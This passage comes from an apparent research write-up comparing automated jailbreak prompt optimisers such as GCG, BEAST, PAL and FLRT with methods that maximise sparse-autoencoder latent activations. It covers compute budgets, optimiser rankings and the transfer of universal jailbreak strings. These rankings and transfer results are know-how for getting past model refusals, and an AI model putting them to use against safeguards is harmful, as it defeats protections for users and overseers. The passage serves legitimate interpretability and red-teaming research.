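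Cardoso and colleagues' GCG scored 9,600 candidates per latent, close to that smallest budget, though it took smaller steps and split them among six prompts. The main jailbreak ranking is for searches about 27 times as large. The ranking at $10^{16}$ FLOPs is more relevant to quick searches over many latents, and it agrees only moderately with the main one. PAL came first and HotFlip last at every budget, so those two placings are the safest to carry over.

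Factors other than budget may also contribute. BEAST takes its tokens from the model's own predictions, and latents respond to patterns in ordinary text, so likely tokens may suit a latent better than they suit a jailbreak. However, reading the activation at the last token puts BEAST at a disadvantage because it can only append tokens. Testing BEAST and GCG on latents with equal FLOPs, at several budgets, would separate these effects from the effect of budget.

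### How the two tasks differ

A jailbreak can succeed in many ways. Cardoso and colleagues give the example of a prompt that suppresses the model's tendency to refuse and also redirects its attention, either of which might be enough. An activation target requires the prompt to produce a high value at one specific site inside the model. Fewer prompts will do this, so a search that relies on lucky swaps is less promising.

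The objectives also reward partial progress differently. The jailbreak loss sums the negative log-probability of each token in the target response, so a prompt that makes only the first few tokens likelier already scores better. A latent's activation is a single number that may barely change until the right word appears. The jailbreak loss also can't fall below zero, so a search that gets close has essentially finished, whereas the highest activation a latent can reach is unknown. Jailbreak success rates are therefore a poor guide to how strongly an optimiser can activate a latent, since two optimisers that both succeed on nearly every jailbreak could still reach very different activations. Rankings by loss, as in TROPT, are a better guide.

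A lot of progress on jailbreaks has come from better objectives. In Sitawarin and colleagues' experiments, one change to the objective accounted for 20 of the 32 points that separated their improved GCG from the original. This kind of progress doesn't carry over to driving an activation, because a researcher who wants to know what a latent responds to has already fixed the objective, apart from choices such as the readout and whether to use pre-activations.

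Hours of searching are easy to justify when the resulting prompt can be reused. Zou and colleagues optimised a single string on 25 instructions, and it then worked on 84% of 100 new ones for Llama-2-7B-Chat. But a prompt for one latent is of no use for the next, so each latent needs its own search. At an hour per latent, covering the 16,384 latents of one SAE would take a single GPU almost two years, or 15 days at the 80 seconds per latent that Cardoso and colleagues report.

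Each latent also belongs to one particular model, which rules out PAL's original idea of using gradients from a similar model. This matters little, because anyone who can read a latent's activation can normally compute its gradient too.

When the target is a latent, there are no filters to get past, so fluency matters mainly because it makes the optimised prompt easier for a person to read. Neither TROPT's loss ranking nor Cardoso and colleagues' win rates take fluency into account, so both may understate the value of beam search to a researcher who wants readable prompts.

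### What activation research has borrowed so far

The jailbreak optimiser FLRT grew out of the activation optimiser EPO, and the extra edits FLRT added have since been used to drive SAE latents.

| Method | Use on internal features |
|---|---|
| GCG | Tested on SAE latents and residual stream vectors, and the basis of EPO |
| BEAST | Tested on SAE latents, and the model for ADAPT's starting procedure |
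| FLRT's insertions, deletions and logit swaps | All three in Cardoso and colleagues' version of EPO, logit swaps also in ADAPT |
| MAC | No published test found |
| PAL | No published test found |
| RAL | No published test found |

Activation researchers have thus yet to try the methods that rank highest for jailbreaking. The list of candidates is also growing. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov et al., 2026) reports that coding agents given more than 30 existing methods and a fixed compute budget produced stronger optimisers.

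Filling the gap would take little compute. Cardoso and colleagues' GCG used about $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs per latent, or $2 \times 10^{17}$ for all 486 latents in their benchmark. Ben-Tov and Sharif allowed more than that for each of their 2,520 jailbreak runs. MAC, PAL and RAL could all be run on the full set of latents with about as much compute as two of those jailbreak runs.
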